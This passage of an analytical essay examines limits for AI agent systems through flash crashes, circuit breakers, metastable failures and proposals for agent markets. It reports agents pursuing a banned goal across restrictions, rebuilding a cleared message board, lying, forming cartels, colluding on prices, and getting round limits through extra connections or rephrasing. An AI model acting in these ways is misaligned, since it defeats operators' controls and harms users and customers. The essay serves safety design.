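It is much less certain that the pause also caused the recovery. CME Group (2010) credits it with "ultimately leading to the market rally", because it gave buyers time to place orders. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news. But by Duffy's own account, a fund that tracks the same index began to recover at about the same moment, even though it traded on the stock markets, which had no such pause. The fund's buyers may have been reacting to the pause in the futures market, where prices often move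 first, or buyers may have been returning to both markets anyway. A pause that begins only after an extreme fall will also tend to come just before a recovery, even if it has no effect. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare many similar falls with and without a pause.

Some individual shares kept falling after the futures had recovered. Duffy blames inconsistent rules. He says that when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share, orders moved to other exchanges with fewer buyers and no comparable protection. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell to one cent about 100 seconds after the exchange slowed trading in them. His timings for Procter & Gamble also fit this explanation, but those for his third example, 3M, do not, because its price reached its low almost five minutes before the exchange slowed trading. In June 2010, the SEC approved a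 rule requiring all US exchanges to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes.

An older market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because the Dow fell by just under 10%, and the threshold at that time of day was 20%.

### Would the same limits work on AI agents?

In all three cases, someone could measure a quantity that tracked the failure, and the limit acted before the damage became serious. The agents could not easily avoid the limit, or had little reason to, and the losses it caused were acceptable.

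| Limit | What triggers it | How quickly it acts | Who applies it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller windows | A missing acknowledgement | When the sender's timer runs out | Software on each sending computer | Slower transfers |
| Selective random rejection | Regular swings in a server's load | After the swings have begun | Each server | About a third of requests rejected during long delays |
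| Trading pause | Stop orders that would move the price too far | Before the next stop order executes | The exchange | Five seconds without trades |

None of these cases involved AI agents, so how far the results apply to them is a matter of inference.

An AI agent cannot get past a limit based on load by rephrasing a request, because a server can count requests without interpreting them. Rephrasing does help against limits that depend on meaning. To enforce a rule of one retry per refusal, the fare service would have to recognise that "the cheapest train to Leeds after five" and "low fares to Leeds this evening" are the same request. An agent can also pack ten searches into one request, but the operator can respond by limiting computing time instead of the number of requests. Operators have no comparable quantity to limit if the harm appears only when someone combines many innocent-looking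 tasks, as in the espionage campaign that Anderson describes.

Speed is often less of a problem with language-model agents, because a model usually takes seconds to make a decision, while a server can refuse a request in milliseconds. However, agents can write programs that act much faster than they do, as in Anthropic's job-queue experiment, and a limit has to act as fast as those programs. A limit also needs a measurement to trigger it. OpenAI's agents took hours to gather on their unsanctioned message board, which was slow enough for an automatic halt, but the halt would have worked only if someone had been counting the messages there.

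New accounts affect the three limits differently. The trading pause applies to everyone, so a trader gains nothing by opening another account. Random rejection doesn't depend on identity either, but it gives an advantage to agents that send duplicate requests. If a server rejects a third of requests, an agent has a 67% chance of getting a single request through, and a 96% chance of getting at least one of three copies through. Window rules are the easiest to get around, because each connection has its own window. If all connections get equal shares, an agent with nine connections gets 90% of the link's capacity when it shares the link with an agent that has one. An agent that can write and run its own networking code may also be able to leave out the rule. The informal compliance of 1988 is therefore a poor model for AI agents, and Jacobson's plan to have gateways drop greedy senders' packets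 is a better one.

Agents that coordinate outside the limited system can make a limit more or less effective. If the agents in Klein and colleagues' simulation could tell one another the current length of the queues, their information would be fresher, and the swings might disappear without any rejections. But the agents could also agree to move together to a service with no limit. The SEC could prevent this for shares because it had authority over all US stock exchanges, whereas the fare service has no authority over other websites that sell the same tickets.

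The drawbacks of limits are also harder to accept when agents' actions have lasting effects. A computer can resend a lost packet without harm, and most traders can wait five seconds. But if a limit stops a travel assistant after it has paid for a hotel but before it has booked the train, the user may end up with a room they can't reach. An operator can reduce this problem by applying the limit before a task begins, or by letting agents finish a group of linked actions.

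The limits on packets and requests also let some excess through before they take effect, which is acceptable when the excess causes a few seconds of delay but not when it causes permanent harm.

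## Why do some limits make failures worse or move them elsewhere?

An operator who cannot accept any excess may want a limit that acts early. In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced a circuit breaker that paused share trading for 15 minutes when an index of large companies had moved by 5%, and ended trading for the day at 7%. MIT Sloan reports that it triggered on two of its first four days and that China quickly abolished it. On both days, the index reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming after the 5% pause. On the second, 7 January, the market closed for the day less than half an hour after opening.

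Traders knew both thresholds, so the breaker could change their behaviour before it triggered. A limit can worsen a failure in this way whenever agents can anticipate it and would lose something if it triggers.

### Selling before the market closes

Someone who has to sell shares today can normally wait for a better price. If a large enough fall would stop trading for the day, waiting is riskier, and the risk grows as the price approaches the threshold. Suppose each fall of one percentage point makes holders sell enough to lower the price by a further *g* points. Those sales prompt others, so an initial fall of one point grows to 1/(1 − *g*) points, by the same sum as in the cascades of shared posts. With invented numbers, a gain *g* of 0.2 turns a one-point fall into 1.25 points. If the nearby threshold raises the gain to 0.6, the total is 2.5 points. An index already down 3% would end up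 down 4.25% in the first case, but would pass a 5% threshold in the second.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing derive a similar effect from investors who disagree about the market's prospects. The optimists hold more shares, partly with borrowed money. They cannot reduce this risk while the market is closed, so they have to reduce it beforehand. At the threshold, the pessimists' views set the price. Volatility therefore rises as the price nears the threshold, which makes a halt more likely (economists call this the magnet effect). In the model, a breaker can still benefit investors if much of the trading is misguided speculation.

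Other theoretical work is divided. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy reports that halts are harmful in most models, because prices cannot reflect all available information while trading is stopped, but that Kodres and O'Brien (1994) found cases in which price limits benefit society. CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) supports circuit breakers only as a last-resort safeguard, since they can disrupt trading and slow how quickly prices adjust to news.

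The magnet effect is hard to observe because a market that has fallen by 4% on bad news will often fall by another 1% anyway. Berkman and Steenbeek addressed this by studying Japanese share-index futures that traded both in Osaka, which had strict price limits, and in Singapore, which had looser ones. They found no sign that Osaka's limits attracted the price. Arak and Cook also found no magnet effect in US Treasury bond futures.

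The Chinese case is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because investors had other reasons to sell, including a falling currency. Share prices also kept falling after the breaker was gone, and Shanghai's main index lost more than 6% on 26 January. But the rapid falls from 5% to 7% fit the theory, because after the first pause the market could fall only two more percentage points before traders would be unable to sell for the rest of the day. The first two thresholds of the US breaker are further apart, at 7% and 13%. It triggered on four days in March 2020, and the market never reached the second threshold.

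The length of the halt probably matters too. Traders have little reason to rush to avoid a five-second pause like the one in the Flash Crash, but good reason to avoid being locked in overnight. Fare assistants would face a similar incentive if the service closed for the day after a fixed number of requests. Each would do better to search early, so the service would close sooner.

### Preventing small blackouts

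A limit can cause trouble even when agents do not anticipate it, by preventing the small failures that would have led someone to make the system stronger.

Suppose ten power lines can each carry 100 units and each carries 80. If one fails, its load shifts to the other nine, which then carry about 89 each. The grid survives, but the customers at the end of the failed line lose power, and their complaints lead the company to strengthen the network. Now suppose the company installs automatic switches that reconnect those customers at once. Nobody complains, so the company doesn't strengthen the lines. If demand grows by 2% a year, each line carries just over 90 units after six years. When the next line fails, the other nine have to carry just over 100 each, and the whole grid goes down.

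Carreras, Dobson, Newman and colleagues simulated power grids in which demand grows slowly and engineers strengthen the lines that failed in a blackout. When a random event knocks out a line, the power it carried can overload others. Growing demand raises the risk of blackouts and the upgrades lower it, which keeps the grid close to the point at which cascades can become very large. Some protective measures made blackouts of all sizes rarer. Others prevented small blackouts but made large ones more frequent, because the grid then ran with more of its lines near their limits.

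The claim that preventing small blackouts can cause large ones comes from models, and researchers have not confirmed it on real grids. The models do reproduce the heavy tail found in records of North American blackouts. But severe storms could also produce a heavy tail, and the pattern does not show what happens when a company suppresses small blackouts. To test that, researchers would need to observe similar grids with different protection for long enough to count their large blackouts.

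Companies that run computer services make a similar trade, usually knowingly, when they use a cache, a fast store of recent answers. The cache protects the database from ordinary load but makes its own failure much more serious. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache handles 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000 a second. If it does and the cache then fails, the database receives ten times what it can handle.

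### Retries that keep an overload going

The cache can also have trouble recovering. It refills from the database's answers, but an overloaded database answers too late, so the cache stays empty and the overload continues. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a common framework for such cases. A metastable failure is an overload that sustains itself after the event that triggered it has ended.

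Retries are the most common cause, although they are a sensible precaution for a single program.

Suppose a service can process 1,000 requests a second and its clients need 800. Each request times out after one second, and the client retries it up to three times. If the server then stops for five seconds, clients send 800 requests in the first second, 800 new requests and 800 retries in the next, and 3,200 requests a second from the fourth second on. When the server restarts, 11,200 requests are waiting, which is more than 11 seconds of work. The server processes them in order, so each request times out long before its answer arrives. Clients therefore keep sending 3,200 requests a second, and the queue grows by 2,200 a second. The server runs at full capacity but completes almost no useful work, even though the original fault is gone and clients still need only 800 requests a second.

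A retry budget prevents this. If each client limits its retries to 10% of its new requests, the load never exceeds 880 requests a second, and the server catches up.

| | No retries | Up to three retries per request | Retry budget of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest load, in requests a second | 800 | 3,200 | 880 |
| Requests waiting when the server restarts | 4,000 | 11,200 | 4,320 |
| What happens next | The queue clears in 20 seconds | The queue keeps growing | The queue clears in a little over half a minute |
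| Demand below which recovery is certain | 1,000 | 250 | 909 |

The last row uses a theorem by Huang and colleagues. If the feedback can multiply the load by at most *w*, and the server's own capacity does not deteriorate, the service always recovers from a temporary fault when

normal demand < capacity / *w*

Three retries make *w* equal to 4, because each request can be sent four times. A 10% retry budget makes it 1.1. With unlimited retries, no level of demand is certain to be safe. The multipliers also compound when one service calls another. If a request passes through three services in a row and each call can be retried three times, the last service may receive 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, copies.

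The budget has little effect in ordinary operation. If 2% of requests fail, clients can retry all of them. During a complete outage, clients can't retry most failed requests, but most of those retries would have failed anyway.

A per-request limit on retries may still be safe if the server discards excess work early. Suppose the server keeps its queue short enough to answer every accepted request in time, and refusing the others takes almost no processing. It would then complete up to 1,000 useful requests a second, more than the 800 that clients need, so the overload would clear despite the retries.

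Huang and colleagues reproduced a metastable failure on a real database that had three copies and handled about 6,200 requests a second. Clients waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times. The experimenters then briefly restricted the main server's processor.

| Reduction in processing power | Duration | Normal load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 a second | Recovered |
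| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 a second | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 a second | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 a second | Recovered |

In the second case, clients' attempts rose to about 20,000 a second, while successful requests fell by roughly 90%. A difference of two percentage points or one second determined whether the database recovered.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that these failures arise when components that would each return to normal if left alone disturb one another as they recover, and that overload is only a symptom. In the paper's simulation, a server can process 35 requests per step and clients normally send 30. Clients repeat any unanswered request every four steps, so 20 unanswered requests add five retries per step, which uses up all the spare capacity. The system recovers from a small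 surge in demand, but a larger one starts an overload that never ends, partly because the server spends its time acknowledging requests it has already served.

In that model, the failure can be prevented by having clients wait longer after each unsuccessful attempt or by having the server process original requests before retries. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer the second change because it does not make clients wait. The usual response, turning clients away, reduces the load but does not break the cycle.

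They also describe an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept oscillating. An alarm that detects only overload could miss this kind of failure.

These failures also occur outside experiments. Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, though some reports had too little detail to confirm the classification. Retries sustained more than half of the 21. At least four of 15 major outages over a decade at Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, were metastable. Companies choose which incidents to report and how much to say, so the count can't be used to estimate how common these failures are.

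Engineers sometimes made the next failure more likely when they responded to the last one. In June 2014, servers at an AWS database service overloaded a program that they had to contact regularly to stay in operation. After several failed attempts, the servers took themselves out of service. The engineers concluded that the servers had stopped too early and should keep trying, which removed a limit on the overload. About a year later, servers in another AWS database caused a metastable failure by continuing to retry. Huang and colleagues do not show that the first decision caused the second failure, but the second failure illustrates the danger of that remedy. At Spotify, engineers added detailed logging of failed requests after one incident to help them understand the next. During the next incident, the logging made every retry use more resources and prolonged the overload.

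A client program that stops sending requests when too many fail is also said to have a circuit breaker. In *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, Brooker (2022), an AWS engineer, answers "maybe", depending on the problem. A breaker would stop the flood in the example above. But suppose a service stores its data across ten servers and one fails. A client that sees 10% of its requests fail might stop sending any, and its users would lose access to the nine working servers as well.

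### The AWS outage of October 2025

A fault at AWS on 19 October 2025 shows how several protective mechanisms can fail together. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a disruption in Northern Virginia that lasted more than 14 hours. It is the company's own account, but it is detailed and open about flaws in the company's designs.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the Internet's address directory. An automated planner regularly made new lists of addresses, and three copies of another program, called enactors, installed them. The enactors worked independently in separate locations so that if one failed, the others could carry on. Before installing a list, an enactor checked once that the list was newer than the one in use.

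One enactor passed this check but then ran unusually slowly. Meanwhile, a second enactor installed a much newer list and began to delete old ones. The slow enactor overwrote the newer list with its old one, which the second enactor then deleted because it was out of date. This emptied DynamoDB's directory entry and left the system in a state that no enactor could repair. The check failed because its result was old by the time the enactor acted on it, much as agents in the models of delay act on old reports of load.

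Engineers restored the directory by 2:25 a.m., but a second failure began. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, uses a management program that must hold a current lease on a physical machine before it can start new virtual servers there. Many leases had expired while the database was unavailable. The program tried to renew so many at once that renewals timed out, and it queued further attempts. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits the definition of a metastable failure because it continued after the original fault had ended. The collapse ended only after engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines running the program. All the leases were in place by 5:28 a.m.

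The third failure involved a limit in the stricter sense. AWS uses health checks to take faulty machines out of service. That morning, new virtual servers came into service before their network settings had reached them, so even healthy ones failed the checks. Machines dropped out and returned as the results changed. This overloaded the checking system, which delayed the checks and caused capacity to be removed automatically from whole locations. The remaining machines could not always carry the load. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., which brought the healthy machines back.

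The first failure was a software bug, so bad interactions between well-designed parts explain only part of the outage. The other two failures came from mechanisms that usually make the service more reliable. In response, AWS planned more limits. It would cap how much capacity a load balancer, which distributes requests among machines, can remove after failed health checks, and would adjust the flow of incoming work to the length of the queue. Limits on incoming work had also helped to end the outage, although they caused EC2 to refuse some customers' requests for hours afterwards.

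### When agents keep the goal

A limit can also work as intended where it applies, while the activity moves elsewhere. If the fare service refuses requests above its cap, the assistants may turn to a second website. If both sites query the same railway database, the total load on that database may not fall. Similarly, in the Flash Crash, orders moved to other exchanges after one had slowed trading.

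AI agents can also look for other ways to reach a goal. Emergence AI, the company behind the simulated towns that Akkil and colleagues described, released a second study on 15 September 2026. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes a 16-day trial that exposed the agents to events such as phishing and misinformation. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, each of seven towns had ten agents running on a single model, and an eighth town mixed several models.

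In the town that ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the agents studied their own economy and decided that they needed to contact people outside the simulation. Nobody had asked them to do this. They divided up the work, and four real people eventually replied. According to Inc. Russia, the agents kept this shared goal through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their instructions. After the researchers made outside contact impossible, the agents decided that further work on the goal was pointless and took a "vow of silence". Messages between them fell by about 81%, although they had instructions to keep working.

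If the only aim was to stop outside contact, the last restriction succeeded. But it also coincided with the loss of most of the town's communication, which a count of outside contacts would not have shown. Someone who looked only at the number of messages might have thought the town had become calmer. With fewer messages to read, a monitor would also have less evidence of what the agents were doing.

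The evidence for this sequence is thin. Barkley's report does not mention the four rounds or the fall in messages, so both figures come only from one magazine's account of a company's results. The researchers ran each version of the town only once and warn that the study cannot show how often such behaviour occurs. They also ran no matching town without the restrictions, so something else could have caused some of the fall. If outreach had become the agents' main project, many of their messages would have had no purpose once it ended, whatever they had vowed. Inc. Russia does not report that the agents moved their conversations to another channel.

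Another part of the study suggests why a bad influence can keep affecting agents after it ends. The researchers sent phishing messages to the agents in three waves. In all seven towns that lasted long enough to face the attack, agents recognised the danger and warned others. But some kept using the malicious material or stored it in long-term memory as useful technical information. One agent tried to open a malicious link again about 46 hours after the attack ended. An operator who blocks the source of such messages therefore also has to check what the agents have stored in memory.

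### Measuring again after the limit is in place

The fifth step of the approach is to check that a limit has not changed the agents' responses. The operator has to measure behaviour close to the limit and compare it with behaviour after similar disturbances where the limit does not apply, as Berkman and Steenbeek did with two exchanges. Comparing the restricted quantity before and after the limit is introduced is not enough. In China, an operator who made that comparison on quiet days would have found nothing wrong, because traders had no reason to hurry until the index approached the threshold.

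Large failures can be too rare to show quickly whether a limit works. Suppose a grid has a large blackout once in ten years on average, and a new protective measure doubles that rate. There is still a 37% chance that no large blackout will occur in the first five years. If small blackouts became less frequent over the same period, the measure would look like a success. Measuring spare capacity gives an earlier warning. In the example of the ten power lines, an engineer recording the loads would see them approach 90 units long before the failure.

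An operator can test whether a service recovers by causing a short fault under controlled conditions, with the limit active, and checking whether the load returns to normal after the fault ends. A single test can mislead, since the database in the experiment would have passed a test that cut processing power by 78% but failed one that cut it by 80%. Tests therefore need to vary the size and length of the fault and the level of demand. After its outage, AWS said it was building tests for its lease-renewal process, which had no established recovery procedure when it collapsed.

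Models can reduce the number of such tests. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulation and programs that imitate real services to predict when a service becomes vulnerable. An engineer refines the model step by step. Farahbakhsh and colleagues instead specify the shocks a system must withstand and try to prove that it will always recover from them. They redesigned the gaming platform's server manager this way and showed that the proof did not require knowing the original fault. Both approaches cover only what the engineers put into the model, so a new kind of agent or a new way of retrying requires a new analysis.

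A limit can become unsafe even if no new agents are added. The retry budget of 10% protects a service with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second as long as demand stays below about 909. If demand grows from 800 to 910, the budget allows 1,001 requests a second, which is more than the service can handle. The operator has to repeat the calculation whenever demand, capacity or the retry rule changes.

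To detect displacement, the operator has to measure beyond the part of the system that the limit covers. The fare service could ask the railway how much traffic its database receives in total and whether users still get their tickets. An operator of AI agents could compare how much useful work gets done before and after a restriction. In an open system, much of this information belongs to other companies, so the operator may not be able to tell whether demand has disappeared or moved.

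Re-measuring helps only if someone can then change the limit. China suspended its circuit breaker within days, and AWS's engineers were able to switch off the automatic removal of machines during the outage. They turned it back on that afternoon, once EC2 had recovered.

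## What limits are proposed for AI agents, and must they wait for better understanding?

AWS could turn off its automatic removal of machines and later turn it back on because it owned the machines and the software. Nobody has that much control when AI agents from many companies trade or work together. A proposal to limit such agents must therefore explain who would enforce the limits and what the enforcer would need to know.

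### Agent markets with a controlled border

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect AI agents to trade with one another so much that they form an economy of their own. For example, if two users want the same hotel room, one user's assistant might pay the other's to give it up. *Virtual Agent Economies* calls the linked markets where this happens a sandbox economy. Its permeability is the extent to which events inside it affect the human economy, and vice versa. Tomašev and colleagues think a large, highly permeable agent economy will arise by accident if current trends continue, and that a crash inside it could spread to the human economy.

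One proposal is to limit how agents in a market can affect the world outside it. For example, the agents could use their own currency, which their owners could exchange for ordinary money under regulation. If the exchange were capped at $1 million a day, agents could not take more than that out of the market through it, whatever they did inside. But the cap would not stop an agent from deleting a customer's database. People can set such limits without knowing much about how the agents behave, but they need a complete list of the ways the agents can affect the outside world.

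*Virtual Agent Economies* acknowledges that a fully sealed market would be useless, because agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. A partial seal is hard to enforce because its permeability depends on everyone's choices, not just one actor's. If only some exchanges cap conversions, agents can use the others.

Inside the market, every user could receive the same amount of agent currency, which their agents would use to bid for computing time, data and tools. This would limit each user's share of these resources, no matter how many agents they run. Outcomes could still be unequal, because more capable agents may bid more effectively. All of this is still a design, and none of the experiments described below tests such a border.

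### Market rules in layers

Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind later worked out rules for such a market in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They are concerned that many limited agents could together reach artificial general intelligence, the ability to do any task that people routinely do. They propose four layers of protection: the market's own rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside institutions such as courts and insurers.

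The market's rules include a circuit breaker that acts in steps. If agents suddenly trade much faster or one group takes over a resource, the breaker first raises their costs or limits their requests. In a serious case, it pauses all non-essential activity until someone has identified the problem. The operator would keep the exact triggers secret, because agents could otherwise stay just below them. Secrecy might also reduce the rush to act before a known threshold is reached, a rush that may have contributed to China's market closures. But the operator still has to choose the triggers, which requires knowing what normal activity looks like.

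Another rule would require an agent to deposit a bond before taking on a high-stakes task. The agent would lose the bond if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose an agent can gain $1,000 by cheating, keeps the gain even if caught, and has a 20% chance of being caught. Its expected loss is 20% of the bond, so the bond must exceed $5,000 to make cheating unprofitable. To set the bond, the operator must estimate both the possible gain and how often the overseer catches cheats.

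The proposal uses four layers because any one of them may fail. If each layer misses one harmful action in ten, and they fail independently, only one in 10,000 gets past all four. If the same trick defeats every layer, as many as one in ten could get through. *Distributional AGI Safety* states that the layers' failures should be largely uncorrelated. This is difficult to achieve if the monitors run on the same model as the agents. Anderson recommends that monitors always use a different model, ideally from a different family.

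The market's operator would enforce most of these rules, with help from certified human overseers. This concentrates power. A company or group of agents that gained control of the enforcement system could disable it or use it against others. Tomašev and colleagues describe many of their measures as "yet to be fully developed in practice".

### Identities and ways to undo actions

A bond or spending limit is of little use if an agent can return under a new name. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose services that would link each agent to a person or company accountable for it. Each running copy of an agent would have an ID, which could also show which other agents it had created. A trusted intermediary could keep the owner's name private and release it only when necessary, for example in a legal dispute.

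An ID lets a service enforce limits on each agent or company, though the ID itself does not limit what an agent does. The service can enforce these limits without knowing how an agent will behave, as long as it knows who is responsible for the agent.

Certificates would carry stronger claims, for example about which tools an agent can use or how closely a person supervises it. A certificate is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites with a privacy certificate from TRUSTe were less trustworthy than those without one. TRUSTe had often not carried out the checks it claimed to make.

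Online services could also give agents a separate channel. If a harmful message began to spread from agent to agent, a service could close this channel while people kept using the ordinary website. The service could attract agents to the channel by allowing them more requests there. Chan and colleagues think this may be urgent, because agents that learn to use ordinary websites well will have less reason to switch.

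Rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions, limit how long some kinds of damage last. Banks already reverse fraudulent payments, and two users might agree that a deal between their agents is void if one agent manipulated the other. But nobody can roll back a physical injury, and users may supervise their agents less if they expect someone else to undo mistakes. An agent may also repeat an action after it has been undone. Anderson reports that OpenAI cleared its agents' original message board without noticing what it was, and that the agents eventually set it up again.

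A single bank or website can offer useful rollbacks on its own, but IDs help only if other services recognise them. Chan and colleagues present all of these services as directions for research and do not test whether they make groups of agents safer.

### Experiments with and without rules

Several experiments from 2026 test individual rules like those in these proposals. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) placed two sellers, both running on DeepSeek-V3.1, in a simulated market for 300 rounds. The sellers could not exchange messages, but each saw the other's past prices. Garra told some pairs to avoid anything that would undermine profitability and reminded others that lower prices usually sell more.

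Garra compared unregulated markets with three alternatives. In one, the instructions warned the sellers that someone was monitoring the market. In another, the simulation reduced a seller's profit if it kept its price above the competitive level, and the reduction grew with the accumulated overcharge. In the third, an extra seller joined and chose random prices near the competitive level. The result is an index:

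(average price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

It is 0 at the competitive price, 1 at the price a monopolist would choose, and negative below the competitive price.

| Rule | Sellers told to protect profitability | Sellers reminded that lower prices sell more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Reduced profits | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Extra seller | −0.37 | −0.57 |

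Reducing profits brought the first group close to the competitive price. In the second group, which had not been overcharging on average, prices rose slightly under both the warning and the reduced profits. This rise may be due to chance, since each figure comes from only seven runs, and Garra calls the results exploratory. The extra seller had the largest effect, but it also took customers from the others and pushed prices below the competitive level, recalculated for three sellers. Garra notes this may be too much pressure.

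The rule that reduces profits can be applied with little knowledge of the agents, but it requires detailed knowledge of the market. Garra could calculate the competitive and monopoly prices because the simulation used a known formula for demand. A real regulator would have to estimate them, and if the estimates were wrong, it could punish fair prices or permit high ones.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of fines on a different kind of collusion. Two firms each decided how much of two products to make, and they could collude by dividing the market so that each dominated one product. The experiment had 90 runs without rules, 90 with a written ban on collusion in the instructions, and 90 with a program that monitored the market and punished violations. Penalties began with a warning, rose to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of a round's profit,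 and could include a temporary suspension. Firms could earn credits towards lower fines by returning to competition.

The share of runs with severe collusion fell from 50% without rules to 5.6% with enforcement. On a scale from 0 to 4, average collusion was 3.10 without rules, 3.02 with the written ban and 1.82 with enforcement. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models, so the effect does not depend on one model.

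However, the program fined firms for concentration and specialisation, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues then used the same quantities to measure collusion. The result shows that the firms responded to fines on those quantities, but it is weaker evidence that customers benefited. Also, if each firm makes one product more cheaply, as in the earlier experiment this one builds on, some specialisation is efficient, and a fine could push firms towards more expensive production.

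The two experiments do not show whether rules should be secret. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues told the firms what the program monitored and how it punished them, while Garra kept the formula hidden, and both approaches reduced collusion.

Evidence on reputation is less encouraging. *CoopEval* (2026) compared ways to sustain cooperation between language models in games where each player gains by acting selfishly. Showing players one another's record worked significantly worse than having the same players meet repeatedly. The models cooperated less with players that had cooperated in the previous round than with players that had no record. A market could still use reputation to exclude agents that break its rules, since this does not depend on how other agents interpret the record. In the same experiments, agents often began cooperating after one proposed a well-designed agreement, especially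 when they could make contracts.

An operator can also add its own agents to support cooperation. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, a 2026 study of language models, found that cooperation declined over the first ten rounds when nobody intervened. When 10% of the group were these added "anchoring agents", the decline almost stopped, and when 20% were, cooperation grew.

*Agent Bazaar* (2026) tested a similar idea in a simulated market where five firms competed for 50 customers over 365 days. Some firms had extra instructions and software meant to stabilise the market. These measures helped, but when customers compared all five firms, the bankruptcy rate stayed above 65% even if every firm had them. Each combination of settings was run only three times. The main danger in this market was bankruptcy, so a rule that pushed prices down could make bankruptcy more likely, although such a rule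 helped in Garra's market.

Garra's and Bracale Syrnikov's markets had only two agents each, which makes them weak evidence about rules for thousands.

### Three views on what should come first

The case for studying agents before limiting them is that a badly chosen limit can do harm, as China's circuit breaker may have done. Training agents to be safer can also have side effects. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training and partly to training for business tasks. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left such training out for a later model.

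Anthropic suggests that simple limits may also fail because a change that helps agents with one task may hurt them in another. In one of its tests, an agent chose between options such as travel routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. When that scout lied often, agents running on Sonnet models chose correctly only 62% of the time, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Making agents more sceptical might help them here. But in another test, on group decisions, agents already gave too little weight to a lone member with the decisive facts, and more scepticism would make that worse.

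Human institutions handle this by treating sources differently. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with something to gain but protect a lone witness. Anthropic calls for environments that put comparable social pressure on agents, and for new social systems designed for participants that can copy and improve themselves. It wants researchers to find the conditions for safe interaction "deliberately and early", not after agents are widely used. Of these sources, Anthropic comes closest to the view that study should come first, but it does not argue that limits should wait.

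Waiting also has drawbacks, because agents already share markets and code repositories. Results also go out of date. Anthropic's swarms of coding agents behaved very differently from one generation of models to the next, so a limit based on a study of older models might not suit newer ones.

Others would impose cautious limits now and learn from the results. *Virtual Agent Economies* argues that guardrails must be in place beforehand because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, too fast for people to supervise. In an interview with Mishra for the news site Verdict, Satya Nitta, chief executive of Emergence AI, advised companies to start with narrow uses, limited tools, clear permissions and human oversight. He also recommended testing agents over long periods and alongside agents that run on other models.

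Nitta also argues that language models need to operate inside a structure that can constrain their actions "with mathematical certainty". Emergence is developing such systems and has started pilot projects in the semiconductor industry, so it would profit if companies took this advice. Its simulated towns do not show that this approach works, because none was formally verified.

Imposing limits first is risky because a limit that looks cautious, such as a ban on messages, may also block useful warnings and agreements.

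The most restrictive view is that operators should limit the number, autonomy or connections of agents until they know how agents behave at scale. Tomašev and colleagues come closest to this view, saying that higher-risk sectors, though not all sectors, may require agents to pass tests in a sealed market first. Chan and colleagues point out more generally that restricting an agent's interactions also restricts the harm it can do.

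Operators may not learn enough from a restricted group of agents to lift the restriction. In experiments by Willis and colleagues, strategies that did well in groups of four did badly in groups of 64. An operator would have to let the group grow in stages and measure its behaviour each time, which is close to setting cautious limits and learning from them.

### A repository opened to 1,000 agents

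Suppose the owner of a code repository opens it to 1,000 agents from ten companies. At the rate of the older models in Anthropic's swarms of 80, they would propose about 11,000–12,000 changes in 12 hours. If the repository's computers can test only 6,000 changes in that time, the owner can set a cap of 6,000 on the first day and allow each company 600 changes. A company would gain nothing by adding agents, as long as the owner can tell which company each agent belongs to.

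The owner can also let agents propose changes but bar them from approving changes, deleting the project's history or altering one another's accounts. These restrictions would have blocked much of the sabotage among Anthropic's three agents with incompatible goals. The repository keeps earlier versions, so the owner can reverse a bad change, but not after users have installed it. A delay between approving a change and releasing it would leave time to catch mistakes. The owner can set all these limits without predicting what the agents will do.

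How many changes should be open at once is harder to decide, because changes can conflict. If any two open changes conflict with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a given change among *n* conflicts with none of the others is

(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

With *p* at 0.1%, about 92% of changes are free of conflict when 80 are open, but only 37% when 1,000 are. To keep the share at 80%, the owner would have to cap open changes at about 224, or about 447 if *p* is half as large. The owner therefore has to measure *p* and remeasure it as the group grows, because agents on the same model may choose the same tasks and conflict more often than independent agents would.

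The owner could test this estimate by adding agents in stages. If *p* is 0.1%, about 91% of changes should be free of conflict when 100 are open, and about 82% when 200 are. If only 60% were free of conflict at 200, the owner would know that the formula does not describe this group and could stop adding agents.

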